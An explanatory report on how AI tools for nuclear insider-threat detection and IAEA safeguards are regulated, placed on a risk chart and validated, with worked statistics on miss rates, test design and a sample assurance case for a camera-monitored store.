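# Oversight, validation and backup for AI in nuclear security and safeguards

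## What do nuclear security and safeguards do, and where is AI used in them?

Nuclear security and nuclear safeguards are two systems for keeping nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, away from people who would misuse it. Nuclear security covers the measures a State and its nuclear site operators take against theft, sabotage and unauthorised access, such as fences, guards, locks and background checks on staff. Safeguards are the checks an outside inspectorate makes to establish that a State keeps its nuclear material in peaceful use. For most of the world, that inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. In the European Union, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) also carries out inspections.

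Nuclear security and safeguards share a good deal of equipment, and both depend on careful records, but they address different threats. Security managers worry about thieves, saboteurs and insiders, meaning people with authorised access who could steal, sabotage or help others do so. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that virtually every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known involved an insider, which is why they get special attention. In safeguards, the potential threat is the State itself. A government that wanted a weapon could order its operators to move the material and its guards to let them, so good security at the site does not protect against this.

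Responsibility for nuclear security within a State "rests entirely with that State", according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025). The agency coordinates and advises but does not guard anything. It is, however, responsible for safeguards. Madden, who evaluates safeguards for the IAEA, defines them in *Viewpoint* (2026) as technical measures to verify that material in peaceful activities does not go to nuclear weapons. In this field, verification means that an inspectorate checks what a State has declared.

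### How inspectors check a State

In material accounting, the operator starts with the stock at the beginning of a period, adds what arrived, subtracts what left, and compares the result with the amount measured at the end. For example, a plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should have 110 kg. If it measures 109.6 kg, the 0.4 kg difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF). This does not necessarily mean theft, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and vessels. Security staff use these accounts to detect theft, and inspectors use them to check the State's declarations.

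Missing nuclear material is judged against the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which a bomb cannot be ruled out, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The speed of detection also matters, and the IAEA (2025) told Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

Inspectors cannot recount all the material every month, so they also use containment and surveillance, which means seals, cameras and similar devices that show whether someone moved or touched the material. A tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, gives cameras in spent-fuel stores and seals on reactor components as examples. An inspector who has measured the contents of a container once can rely on that measurement later if the seal is intact and the footage has no gap. This is called continuity of knowledge, an unbroken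 record that verified material has not changed or moved unseen. It is much easier to lose than to rebuild, and Georgia Tech offers North Korea as the example. The country expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009, and outsiders have since had to make do with satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data.

Seals and cameras help only where the IAEA knows there is something to watch. Elsewhere, it relies on analysis at headquarters. A team for each State identifies the routes by which that State could obtain enough nuclear material for a bomb, including routes through hidden plants, and estimates how long each would take. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sorts the routes into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five) and long term (five or more). The IAEA checks short routes, and those that involve the most sensitive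 material, more often and more intensively. The same teams also collect and analyse other relevant information about the State.

Once a year the IAEA uses all of this to draw a safeguards conclusion for each State. The strongest grade, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. A weaker grade covers only the material that the State declared, because the IAEA has not finished evaluating whether there is anything undeclared, or lacks the wider access that an additional protocol to the State's agreement would give it. For 2025 the IAEA drew conclusions for 179 of the 190 States where it applied safeguards, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, which cites the agency's annual statement. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 States, the same number it reported for 2024. It drew no conclusion for the other 11, which have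 little or no nuclear activity and whose agreements still include an old text that suspends the agency's right to carry out checks there.

Safeguards conclusions depend on the IAEA's access to information and facilities. In a letter of 29 January, the IAEA (2026) told Iran that, without declarations, reports and access to the affected facilities, it would not be able to conclude that no declared material had been diverted. The IAEA was not accusing Iran of diversion, and no software could have made up for the missing information and access.

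### The scale of the work

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency's work in 2025 involved nearly 3,000 in-field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. An in-field verification can be an inspection, a check that a facility matches its declared design, or a visit to another location under an additional protocol.

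Xinhua took these numbers from a video at the opening of the agency's November 2026 symposium. The count of verifications also appears in the IAEA's annual statement, which El Balad relays with the addition that the work covered more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. For the cameras and seals the video is the only source, but the figures look right beside the agency's own sheet for 2023, in which the IAEA counted 3,136 verifications, 1,376 cameras and 26,000 seals. (The number of States is less tidy. The annual statement has 190, the video 191 and Madden 192.)

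The numbers of visits, cameras and seals grew little between the two years, but the number of satellite images the agency acquired rose by more than half in two years, from 1,768 in 2023. Few staff are available to handle all this. An IAEA brochure puts the core group at just over 275 inspectors. If 1,400 cameras each took only one picture every ten minutes, they would produce more than 70 million pictures a year, nearly all of them showing nothing happening. An inspectorate would have good reason to want software to go through them first.

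### Where AI comes in

On the security side the fullest survey is the one by Baweja and colleagues, written at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, and dated September 2025. They went through academic papers, government reports and commercial products, and compared what they found with the IAEA's guidance on insiders. They count as AI any system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions with some autonomy, so old-fashioned rule-based software is in, along with neural networks and large language models. They arrived at six groups:

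1. Identity and document verification systems compare a face, a record or a certificate with trusted records, to help staff judge whether applicants are who they claim to be and whether their papers are genuine.
2. Trustworthiness systems go through criminal, financial and employment records. Some flag particular concerns for a person to look into; others boil the whole file down to a single risk score.
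3. Behaviour observation systems build up a picture of normal movement, access and computer use at a site, then flag departures from it.
4. Impairment detection systems look for signs of fatigue, alcohol or drugs in a person's face, eyes, speech, breathing or heart rate.
5. Access control and patrolling systems decide whether to open a door, search X-ray images for prohibited items, or patrol a perimeter by robot or drone.
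6. Material accounting and control systems learn the usual pattern of transactions in the accounts and flag those that might mean theft, whether sudden or spread over a long time.

The groups overlap, since behaviour observation can inform an assessment of fitness for duty, which informs a judgement of trustworthiness. The paper still treats them separately because developers have built separate systems for each level.

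It would be a mistake to read the list as an inventory of what nuclear sites run today. For the five groups that deal with people and places, the examples come from other sectors or from research, and Baweja and colleagues name no nuclear site that operates one. (Sites have good reasons not to advertise their defences, so this is weak evidence that none do.)

Several of these tools are in ordinary use elsewhere. Police across the United States use Clearview AI, a face-recognition app, to locate suspects. Employers buy automated background checks from firms such as Checkr. Automated detection of issues during employment is a central part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, the US government's reformed security-clearance process, which is probably the closest of these examples to a nuclear vetting system. Companies also sell face recognition for doors and software that monitors computer networks or video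 feeds for unusual activity.

Other uses had not gone beyond trials or experiments when the PNNL team wrote. The US Transportation Security Administration was exploring AI for X-ray screening of luggage. New York tried a security robot in its subway and ended the pilot in 2024. One research group used machine learning on a digital twin (a computer model that mimics the real plant) of a research reactor and reported 99% accuracy in classifying signs of weapons-related activity. Another tried clustering algorithms on records of on-site nuclear material.

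The remaining uses are still proposals for nuclear sites. The clearest case is a general trustworthiness score. Lenders score credit risk and Airbnb scores the risk that a guest will damage property, but Baweja and colleagues say that extending such narrow scores to a person's overall reliability needs more research. Products that detect impairment in drivers, such as a dashcam that spots drowsiness, would first have to be adapted to a large facility. Theft alarms in live material accounts have shown little more than promise in studies. The IAEA already uses machine learning in material accounting, but for the more modest purpose of creating synthetic data for outside researchers and for training.

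The PNNL list is about insiders, so it leaves out most of what an inspectorate would want AI for. The two main uses are reviewing images and sorting information. In image review, software selects surveillance pictures in which something relevant may have happened, such as the movement of a fuel container, and an inspector examines them. To sort information, software ranks or groups satellite images, reports and published documents so that analysts first see those most likely to be relevant.

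It is hard to tell from the IAEA's public statements how far it has got with either. An older issue of its Bulletin, which cites figures for 2021, already lists AI among the developments that improve its instruments for gathering and processing information. In October 2025, the IAEA (2025) described AI applications for safeguards as under development. These statements can both be true if some tools are in use and others are still being developed, but neither names a tool. Euratom has its own image-review tool.

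### Who bears the errors

All these systems can make two kinds of error. A miss is a real event that the system fails to flag, and a false alarm is a harmless event or innocent person that it flags. With most systems, the user can trade one for the other by changing the sensitivity. A more sensitive setting catches more thieves but also flags more innocent people.

How bad the trade-off is depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among all the cases examined. Imagine a site with 5,000 staff, one of whom is planning a theft, and a system that flags 99% of real insiders and 1% of innocent staff. It will very probably flag the insider, but it will also flag about 50 other people, so each person flagged has about a 2% chance of being the insider. Baweja and colleagues note that even high classification rates can fail when the event is this rare. They say organisations should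 not use AI to predict insider threats at all, only to supply information to the professionals who make the judgement.

Validation is evidence that a system does its intended job under the conditions in which it will be used. A score of 99% on a digital twin is therefore only weak evidence of how the system will perform in a working reactor hall with contractors, broken lights and a changed shift pattern. Systems meant to detect insider threats are also hard to validate because there are so few known cases that testers use substitutes for real ones.

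Human oversight means that a named person has the power, time and information to check, correct or stop the system. Baweja and colleagues want it for all six groups, but it cannot take the same form in each. A vetting officer can spend a week on a flagged file before anyone acts on it, but a face-recognition lock opens or stays shut before a supervisor can check its decision. The PNNL team expects that access control systems will often make such decisions with little human intervention.

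The two errors also affect different people. For staff, the PNNL report describes the consequences in broad terms: a miss is a lapse in security, and a false alarm damages someone's job or reputation. The table shows the consequences of both errors for each use and adds the two inspectorate tasks.

| Use | Who is harmed by a miss | Who is harmed by a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and document verification | The site and the public, if an impostor gets through | An honest applicant or visitor |
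| Trustworthiness | The site and the public, if a dangerous person gets access | An applicant or employee, who may lose a job |
| Behaviour observation | The site and the public, if an insider carries on | An employee whose habits are merely unusual |
| Impairment detection | Colleagues and the public, if an unfit person stays on duty | An employee with a medical condition, and a shift left short |
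| Access control and patrolling | The site and the public, if an intruder or weapon gets in | An authorised worker stuck outside |
| Material accounting and control | The public, if material leaves unnoticed | The operator, and staff who handled the material |
| Image review | Other States, if a diversion goes unseen | Inspectors, who lose time, and a State with an innocent explanation to give |
| Sorting of information | Other States, if a clue goes unread | Analysts, who lose time, and a State under needless suspicion |

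In most rows, the person harmed by a false alarm has no say over how sensitive the system is, while the manager who sets the sensitivity will be blamed for a miss. The manager therefore has a reason to accept a great many false alarms. Impairment detection is a partial exception, because sending home a guard whom the site needs is itself a safety risk. Even material accounting, which examines kilograms and transactions, can affect individuals, because somebody signed for each transaction. Baweja and colleagues warn that such a system may indirectly reveal what particular people did.

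## Which rules apply, and how do they match oversight to the stakes?

Very little of the law that governs these systems mentions AI. Most nuclear law is older than the technology, and it leaves the operator to choose the equipment and show the regulator that the result is safe and secure. Since 2021, regulators and international agencies have added a good deal of advice on AI, most of it about reactors. They generally favour a graded approach, with controls that get stricter as the consequences of failure grow. Their clearest version of this approach for AI is a chart with four regions.

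### The four-region chart

The chart comes from *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The vertical axis shows how significant a failure would be for safety or security. The horizontal axis shows the AI's autonomy, from systems that help a person decide on the left to systems that act with little or no supervision on the right.

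Regions one and two cover systems whose failure would have little or no effect on safety or security. In region one, a person still makes the decisions, and developers may have more freedom. In region two, the system acts largely by itself, which leaves people less time to correct a fault. The operator has to keep the model up to date and follow an agreed procedure when changing it.

Even a low-stakes system can cause trouble indirectly. The three regulators imagine an AI that reads maintenance data from a plant's turbines and recommends dropping some of the work. That could cause more unplanned turbine stops, some of which would shut down the reactor. Each shutdown would require protection systems to act, which operators try to avoid.

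A failure in either region three or region four could do serious harm, but only region three leaves time for someone to check the output before anyone acts on it. The regulators' examples for region three are tools that help engineers design or maintain safety systems, where a colleague may have weeks to find a mistake. The danger is an error that nobody notices, so the regulators call for a robust process to verify any output. They also warn of common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate protections, as could happen if many sites installed the same AI.

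In region four, the system acts before anyone can check it, even though a person might easily spot the error if given an hour. The regulators say that to make this acceptable, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust component has to limit the damage when it does not.

Elsewhere in the paper, the regulators nearly rule out the first way. They write that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety. An operator who cannot quantify the failure rate will struggle to prove that the AI can be left to operate on its own. The remaining option is a more robust component that can take over, but the regulators accept that in some uses no conventional technology could do so effectively.

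The operator has some control over which region a system is in. A door that opens as soon as face recognition finds a match is in region four. If the door stays shut until a guard has compared the face with a photograph, the same software is in region three, but this requires a guard and creates a queue. A system that is in region three on paper can also end up in region four without anyone deciding to move it. The regulators point out that people may come to trust a system that usually works and stop monitoring it, at which point "the human is no longer an effective backup".

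All this assumes that the job needs AI. The regulators advise using the most appropriate technology and keeping it as simple as possible, because engineers can analyse how simple systems fail. If an operator does install AI, they suggest pairing it with the simplest possible technology to stop unknown failures from causing harm. For example, a switch on a storeroom door can report every opening without training data, while software that infers openings from video adds new ways to fail. But a switch cannot review millions of surveillance pictures or years of transactions, so the advice does not rule out AI where nobody would otherwise review them.

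The paper has no legal force. The three regulators state in a disclaimer that it sets no requirements and gives no guidance, and that any future rules will follow each agency's usual process. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others don't have to. The regulators also make no claim about how to quantify the risks on the chart, so operators can use the chart to sort systems roughly by risk, but not to determine that one is twice as risky as another.

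### Where the protective uses fall

The paper's examples concern plant and equipment, such as turbines, a control room, fire detection and welds. Neither the regulators nor Baweja and colleagues placed insider-threat systems on the chart. The placements below are therefore an exercise in applying the chart, based on what the PNNL team wrote about who makes the decision in each use. Someone who knows a particular site could reasonably move several of them.

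| Use | Region | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and document verification | Three | An impostor could do serious harm, but staff usually have days to check a match or a certificate |
| Trustworthiness | Three | A vetting officer decides and can go back to the original records |
| Behaviour observation | Three; four for live alarms | Investigators can study an odd pattern for weeks, but a theft in progress leaves them minutes |
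| Impairment detection | Three | A supervisor can order a conventional test before the shift starts |
| Access control and patrolling | Four; three for a robot that only reports | The door opens, or the bag goes through, at once |
| Material accounting and control | Three | Staff can recheck the records and measure the material again |
| Image review | Three | An inspector examines the selected pictures and can return to the recordings |

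There are exceptions within the rows. The synthetic accounting data that the IAEA creates for training belongs in region one, since a flaw in it would not move material or get anyone accused. But if a laboratory used unrealistic data to build a theft alarm, the data could do harm in the way the turbine software could. The two groups also define AI differently. Baweja and colleagues define AI to include a fixed rule that flags every transfer made at night. The three regulators would consider that rule ordinary automation because they reserve the term AI for technologies that learn from data or experience.

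Nearly every use falls in region three, partly because the PNNL team want AI to support human decisions in all six of their groups, which keeps most uses on the left of the chart. The chart is little help to a manager dealing with a passport checker or a personal risk score, because it puts both in the same region. Baweja and colleagues do separate them, expecting that trustworthiness assessment and comprehensive behaviour monitoring may need more oversight, validation and backup than document verification or alarms in the accounts. They also want an especially high standard of performance from access control, because its decisions take effect at once.

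Region three also depends on the assumption that a person with enough time can verify the output, which fits some of these uses badly. A vetting officer can check a flag for an undisclosed conviction against court records, but more time would not help the officer verify a trustworthiness score of 71 out of 100, because no record exists of how trustworthy someone really is. Baweja and colleagues similarly find it much easier to evaluate a system that identifies specific issues, where there is a right answer, than one that produces an overall score. They describe performance as a potentially insurmountable obstacle for trustworthiness systems in general.

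There is a further difficulty with the cases the system does not flag. When review software passes over a picture, the inspectorate acts on that result by not looking at it. Imagine a batch of 100,000 surveillance pictures, three of which show an undeclared movement. The software selects 1,000 pictures, including two of the three. An inspector who examines all 1,000 has checked every alarm and still missed one picture. If she then examines 1,000 of the 99,000 rejected pictures at random, her chance of finding the third is about 1%. For a 95% chance she would have to examine about 94,000, and the software would have saved her almost no work. (A real movement would often show up in several pictures in a row, which would improve the odds.)

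If operators took the regulators' call to verify any output literally, they would therefore defeat the purpose of a system that narrows a search. For the cases nobody looks at, they have to rely on earlier tests of how often the system misses something, and on whatever sample of rejected cases they are able to check.

### What two axes leave out

The chart rates significance of failure on a single axis, but these systems can either miss a threat or raise a false alarm, and the relative harm of these errors differs between systems. At an X-ray gate, a missed weapon is far worse than an unnecessary bag search, so the site can use a very sensitive setting and accept the delays. Impairment detection cannot be set this way, because sending a guard home is also a risk. Baweja and colleagues recommend graded responses that weigh both errors for the role in question. The two systems could sit equally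 high on the chart because their worst cases are equally bad, but still need quite different settings.

The three regulators come close to this distinction when they discuss how to classify software tools. They would consider whether a tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether someone can verify its output by other means. Introducing a fault is similar to a false alarm in vetting, where the system creates a problem that did not exist. However, the regulators apply the idea only to software faults, not to accusations against people.

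It also matters whether anyone can undo the decision. If a lock refuses an authorised worker, a guard can let her in five minutes later. If a site withdraws someone's access, an appeal may restore it, but by then the person may have lost months of pay and the trust of colleagues. A missed theft is worse, since correcting the accounts does not bring back the plutonium. Image review falls in between. As long as the inspectorate keeps the recordings, it can go through them again with better software and discover a diversion, though late. There is a case for allowing more autonomy where mistakes are easy to reverse, even among systems in the same region.

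Unlike a turbine, an insider may try to fool the software that monitors them. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study that advised the British regulator, describes a T-shirt that lets its wearer avoid detection by YOLOv2, a program that finds people and objects in images. Such tricks make ordinary failure rates a poor guide to security. Software that detects 99.9% of ordinary walkers may miss someone in the right shirt almost every time, and anyone who learns the trick can use it at every site with the same software.

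The regulators mention attacks such as tampering with training data and suggest monitoring for manipulation, but the threat of an adversary doesn't affect where a system sits on the chart. For protective uses, it should probably count for a lot. Baweja and colleagues warn that an adversary could attack a material accounting system to hide a diversion or create false alarms, and that someone could manipulate an impairment detector to get a colleague into trouble. In safeguards, the possible adversary is a State, which has more resources than any insider and may control the building, the lighting and what passes in front of the camera.

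The chart also leaves out harm to the people these systems assess. It measures significance by safety and security, so a vetting tool that wrongly rejected 50 applicants a year could count as a minor failure if the site stayed secure. Baweja and colleagues want operators to be able to explain, at every stage, any decision that affects safety, security or livelihoods. They also propose their own graded approach, in which a higher risk score requires more documentation from the decision-maker and more manual review. These requirements would be in addition to any under employment and access-authorisation law.

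These omissions change what a manager should do. Trustworthiness assessment and material accounting are both in region three, but a false alarm in vetting can end a career, whereas one in material accounting usually leads to a recount. An employer that uses AI in vetting therefore needs to be able to explain its decisions to applicants and give them a way to appeal. For material accounting, testing the system against someone who falsifies entries is more urgent.

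### The IAEA's position on safeguards conclusions

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* gives the clearest statement on human control in safeguards. It states that AI outputs still need human validation, and that AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. The paper summarises a workshop that the IAEA Department of Safeguards held in Vienna on 27–29 January 2025, where thirty outside experts from universities, research organisations, governments and companies took part.

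The word "cannot" is ambiguous here. It could describe a technical limit, which someone would have to retest with each new generation of models. It could also be a rule about who answers for a finding that may have serious consequences for a State. The second reading fits better with another passage in the IAEA summary, which lists keeping human control over the process, findings and conclusions as one of the special needs of safeguards. On that reading, the rule would still apply if the software became more capable.

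Even a strict version of the rule would leave AI with considerable influence. Software that ranks documents or selects pictures recommends nothing about a State, but it affects what the people who draw the conclusion see, and an analyst can validate only the material she receives. AI already has some of this influence. In the introduction, two directors in the Department write that AI is already bringing benefits in the review of surveillance footage. That is more definite than the agency's statement nine months later that AI applications were under development, though neither names a tool.

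The workshop's views are not formal policy. A disclaimer assigns them to the participants, and the two directors write only that the insights will inform internal policies and guidelines. A year later, in the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the Department announced an initiative called SGAi. Its purpose is to find uses for AI and deploy it, while ensuring responsible use "through policies, procedures and governance". This describes what the initiative is meant to deliver and names no policy already in force. (An internal one may exist. The Department treats its strategic plan as an internal document too.)

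The same document shows that the Department depends on outside help for some of this work. The 17 capabilities listed as its highest priorities for external support include both AI tools for verification and training to improve staff knowledge of AI. Until the Department publishes a policy, the workshop's statement of principle is the only guidance inspected States have on how far software may influence the judgement about them.

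### What binds operators and inspectorates today

The three regulators' main requirement is that a licensed operator show it adequately controls the risks of its activities, whether or not it uses AI. The laws they list include the UK's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. The regulators admit that existing nuclear standards and guidance were not written with AI in mind, and suggest a gap analysis.

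A site that wants face recognition at a gate would first list the rules and standards that already apply, such as those on computer security. It would then look for features of the AI that these do not cover, such as a match rate that varies between groups of people. Each gap would need a remedy, which could be another AI technique or a conventional measure such as a guard with a list of photographs. The regulators' own example is an AI aid for a reactor control room, but the method is easy to apply to a gate.

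Treaties add obligations for States and for the IAEA. The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires its parties to protect nuclear material and facilities, and includes the graded approach among its principles. According to the IAEA summary, safeguards agreements require the agency to "take full account of technological developments". This gives the agency a reason to consider AI but does not set criteria that an AI tool must meet.

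The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act regulates AI directly, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a company. Software for vetting staff at a nuclear site might be exempt, since its purpose is to keep weapons material from thieves. But if the supplier sells the same product to ordinary employers, or the site also uses it for routine personnel decisions, the Act probably applies because the use is no longer exclusively for national security.

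The EU AI Act classes many systems for hiring people or monitoring staff as high-risk, with duties on record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Those duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. The Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

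Official guidance ranks below law. The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series includes a guide on insiders and several on computer security, and states choose whether to write this guidance into their own rules. ONR has principles for assessing nuclear facilities. The 2021 study for ONR found them strong, although the accompanying guidance would need interpretation to apply meaningfully to AI.

The newest documents are advice or plans. In September 2025 the IAEA published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, which covers power plants. According to its editorial note, it gives experts' opinions rather than a consensus of all member States.

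An exercise called RegLab, run by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, is more directly useful. About 30 regulators, operators, vendors and technologists met in Toronto in October 2025 for the exercise, the agency reported in *AI in nuclear operations*. They examined an imaginary AI that looks for anomalies in a reactor's operating data. Regulators or technical bodies from seven countries support the project, including the three that drew the chart.

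The Nuclear News article *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants wanted tight limits to stop an AI from operating outside the conditions of its training. For high-stakes decisions, they thought an AI's ability to explain its output was not enough and also wanted other barriers, such as fixed rules or a physics model to corroborate the result. Such checks would suit material accounting, where whatever enters a plant must still be there, in the waste or in a shipment. They would help much less with assessing employees' trustworthiness, since nobody has a comparable model of how an honest employee behaves.

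Participants also thought that legal responsibility may shift if regulators get the same live data as operators. A regulator that received an alarm and did nothing might have to share the blame.

| Status | Source | What it means for AI in security and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National nuclear law | The operator must show that it controls the risks, with or without AI |
| Law | Physical protection convention, as amended | Its parties must protect nuclear material, with a graded approach |
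| Law | Safeguards agreements | The IAEA must take account of new technology |
| Law | EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems from December 2027, unless the use is exclusively for national security |
| Guidance | IAEA Nuclear Security Series | Recommended measures on insiders and computer security |
| Guidance | ONR's assessment principles | Apply to AI, but need interpretation |
| Advice | CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | The four-region chart and a preference for simple technology |
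| Advice | IAEA workshop summary | Human validation of outputs; no safeguards conclusions from AI |
| Advice | IAEA publication on power plants | Experts' opinions on deploying AI |
| Advice | RegLab, as Nuclear News describes it | Limits on use and independent barriers |
| Advice | Baweja and colleagues | Checklists for six kinds of insider-threat system |

More rules may follow. The IAEA has started a research project on computer security for AI, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. The NEA is preparing a joint project called AIxpertise. In January 2026 it gathered 67 representatives of 45 organisations to settle the programme, as it reported in *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project*.

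In 2024 the three regulators thought agreed AI standards for the nuclear field were unlikely in the near future, and RegLab's participants were still asking for them in 2026. The NEA's summary, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, lists standards for verifying and validating AI among the priorities for new working groups. In the meantime, an operator has to propose its own evidence that a system works and persuade the regulator to accept it.

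## What evidence can show that such a system works well enough?

Known thefts, diversions and insider attacks are too rare to provide a test set for the software meant to detect them. Reported cases are also a biased sample, because they leave out any that nobody noticed. Software that flagged every reported case could still miss kinds of theft that have never been detected.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on workshops in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through possible uses of AI, including software that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. Careful manufacturing leaves few defects to train the software on, so ONR advises developers to consider at the outset whether data from other applications, or synthetic data, would be suitable. The shortage is worse for software meant to detect theft, whose developers depend almost entirely on such substitutes.

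### Substitutes for real thefts

A hypothetical plant keeps nuclear material in small sealed containers on storeroom shelves. Four fixed cameras film the room, and software flags every clip in which a container leaves its shelf. A guard compares each flagged clip with the list of authorised transfers before the shift ends.

One option is to test the software on a proxy, an event that resembles theft but happens more often. In the store, the obvious proxy is an authorised removal. If staff take out ten containers a week, the site will have footage of 300 removals after 30 weeks, all recorded with its own cameras, shelves and lighting. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, rates real data from the intended application as the most likely to be representative. But authorised workers don't try to hide what they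 are doing, so the footage cannot show how well the software detects a removal that someone is trying to hide.

A developer with no proxy on site can buy or borrow recordings of events elsewhere, such as warehouse thefts. These collections are larger and more varied, but Adelard points out that their mix of cases is unlikely to match the planned use.

Developers can generate as many simulated thefts as they want, including ones too dangerous or expensive to act out. But every simulator simplifies reality, and it is hard to predict how even small simplifications will affect the resulting model. Adelard therefore recommends using simulated data to supplement other sources. If the same simulator produces both the training data and the test data, a good score mainly shows that the software has learned how the simulator behaves. Simulated thefts are also limited to methods that somebody has thought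 of.

In a staged event, a staff member removes a dummy container while the real system is running. This tests the whole chain, from the camera to the guard, under real conditions. But each trial takes time and needs permission, so there will be dozens rather than thousands. The person playing the thief also faces no real consequences if caught and usually follows a script.

A developer can reduce the problem by designing the software to detect events that testers can observe or stage. Containers leave shelves every week, for example, and testers can also stage a removal. A tool that claims to detect malicious intent has no comparable test, because nobody can stage intent.

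### What a clean test proves

Suppose the site stages 59 removals and the software flags all of them. Software that sometimes misses a removal could also flag all 59 by luck, so the result doesn't prove that the software never misses.

If the true miss rate is *p*, the software has a probability of 1 − *p* of flagging any one removal. If the trials are independent, the probability that it flags all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

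(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Independent trials, no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 29 | Just under 10% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

The companies developing the weld software aim for a 90% probability of detection at 95% confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. They could support that claim with 29 trials without a miss. The 2021 study for ONR criticised an international standard for low-speed automated driving that required only about five tests. A system that fails almost half the time could still pass all five.

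The 95% figure means that software with a miss rate of 5% or more would have less than a one-in-20 chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular software has a miss rate below 5%.

A test that allows no misses will also often reject good software. A tool that misses only 1% of removals will fail a 59-trial test about 45% of the time. The site can reduce this risk by planning a longer test from the start. If it runs 93 trials and allows one miss, a pass still supports the claim that the miss rate is under 5%, and the good tool will pass about three times in four.

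Supporting a claim of one miss in a thousand would take nearly 3,000 staged removals, which is impractical. The 2021 study for ONR describes conservative Bayesian inference, a method that can reduce this number. Assessors first state how confident they are in the software, based on how its developers built it. They then assume the least favourable probability distribution of miss rates consistent with that statement, and update it with the test results.

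For example, suppose the assessors are 80% sure that the store software misses no more than 1% of removals. The least favourable assumption is that it misses exactly 1% if they are right and just over 5% if they are wrong. After 38 trials without a miss, they could be 95% sure that the miss rate is no more than 5%. If they had been only 50% sure at the start, they would have needed 72 trials, more than the 59 in the simple calculation.

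The saving therefore depends on the assessors' initial confidence, and they have little to base it on when the system uses AI. British regulators expect a justification of safety software to have two "legs", evidence of excellent production and an independent examination of the finished product. Adelard doubts that the production leg can provide much support for most machine-learning models. Good practice keeps faults out of ordinary software because engineers can trace what a program does to decisions in its design. They cannot do this with a trained model, whose behaviour comes mostly from its data.

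### When 60 trials are really six

The calculations so far assume independent trials. Suppose the site stages 60 removals in six sets of ten, and in each set the same person takes the same container from the same shelf. If the software always gives the same result within a set, the site has effectively run only six trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from about 5% to 39%.

The 2021 study for ONR found signs that misses repeat from frame to frame in published results for software that tracks pedestrians in video. The most accurate of four programs missed about 24% of the pedestrians in individual frames. It also lost about 22% of them for more than four-fifths of the time they were in view. If the misses had been independent, almost nobody would have been lost for that long. Newer programs may miss fewer people, but a tester should still count ten frames of one removal as one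 trial.

Running more trials does not correct for unrepresentative test conditions. Software might detect every removal in 299 daylight trials but miss half the removals at night. If a fifth of real removals happen at night, the overall miss rate is at least 10%, although the trials appeared to show less than 1%.

Testers of conventional software often avoid this by trying extreme values and assuming that the program behaves sensibly between them. Adelard warns that AI may not. Two similar pictures can produce different outputs, and errors have turned up far from the cases where an engineer would expect them. Adelard therefore shares the three regulators' doubts about relying on testing alone.

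### An assurance case for the store

A test result therefore means little until somebody explains what it covers. An assurance case provides that explanation through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In a slide presentation, Adelard (2026) quotes the international standard's definition of assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. A short assurance case for the imagined store might look like this.

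| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a container leaves a shelf, the software flags the clip at least 95% of the time, with no more than five false alarms a day |
| Conditions of use | This store, the present camera positions, normal or emergency lighting, the present container types, and up to four people in the room; a guard reviews every flag before the shift ends |
| Argument | The trials cover these conditions, the developers never saw the test clips, and the results meet limits that the site set beforehand; a weekly stock check limits how long a miss can go unnoticed |
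| Evidence | 93 varied staged removals with one miss; film of 300 authorised removals; 30 weeks of false-alarm counts; records of where the model and its training data came from |
| Doubts left over | No real thief took part; some combinations of conditions had only a few trials; the supplier disclosed only part of the training data; the store will change |

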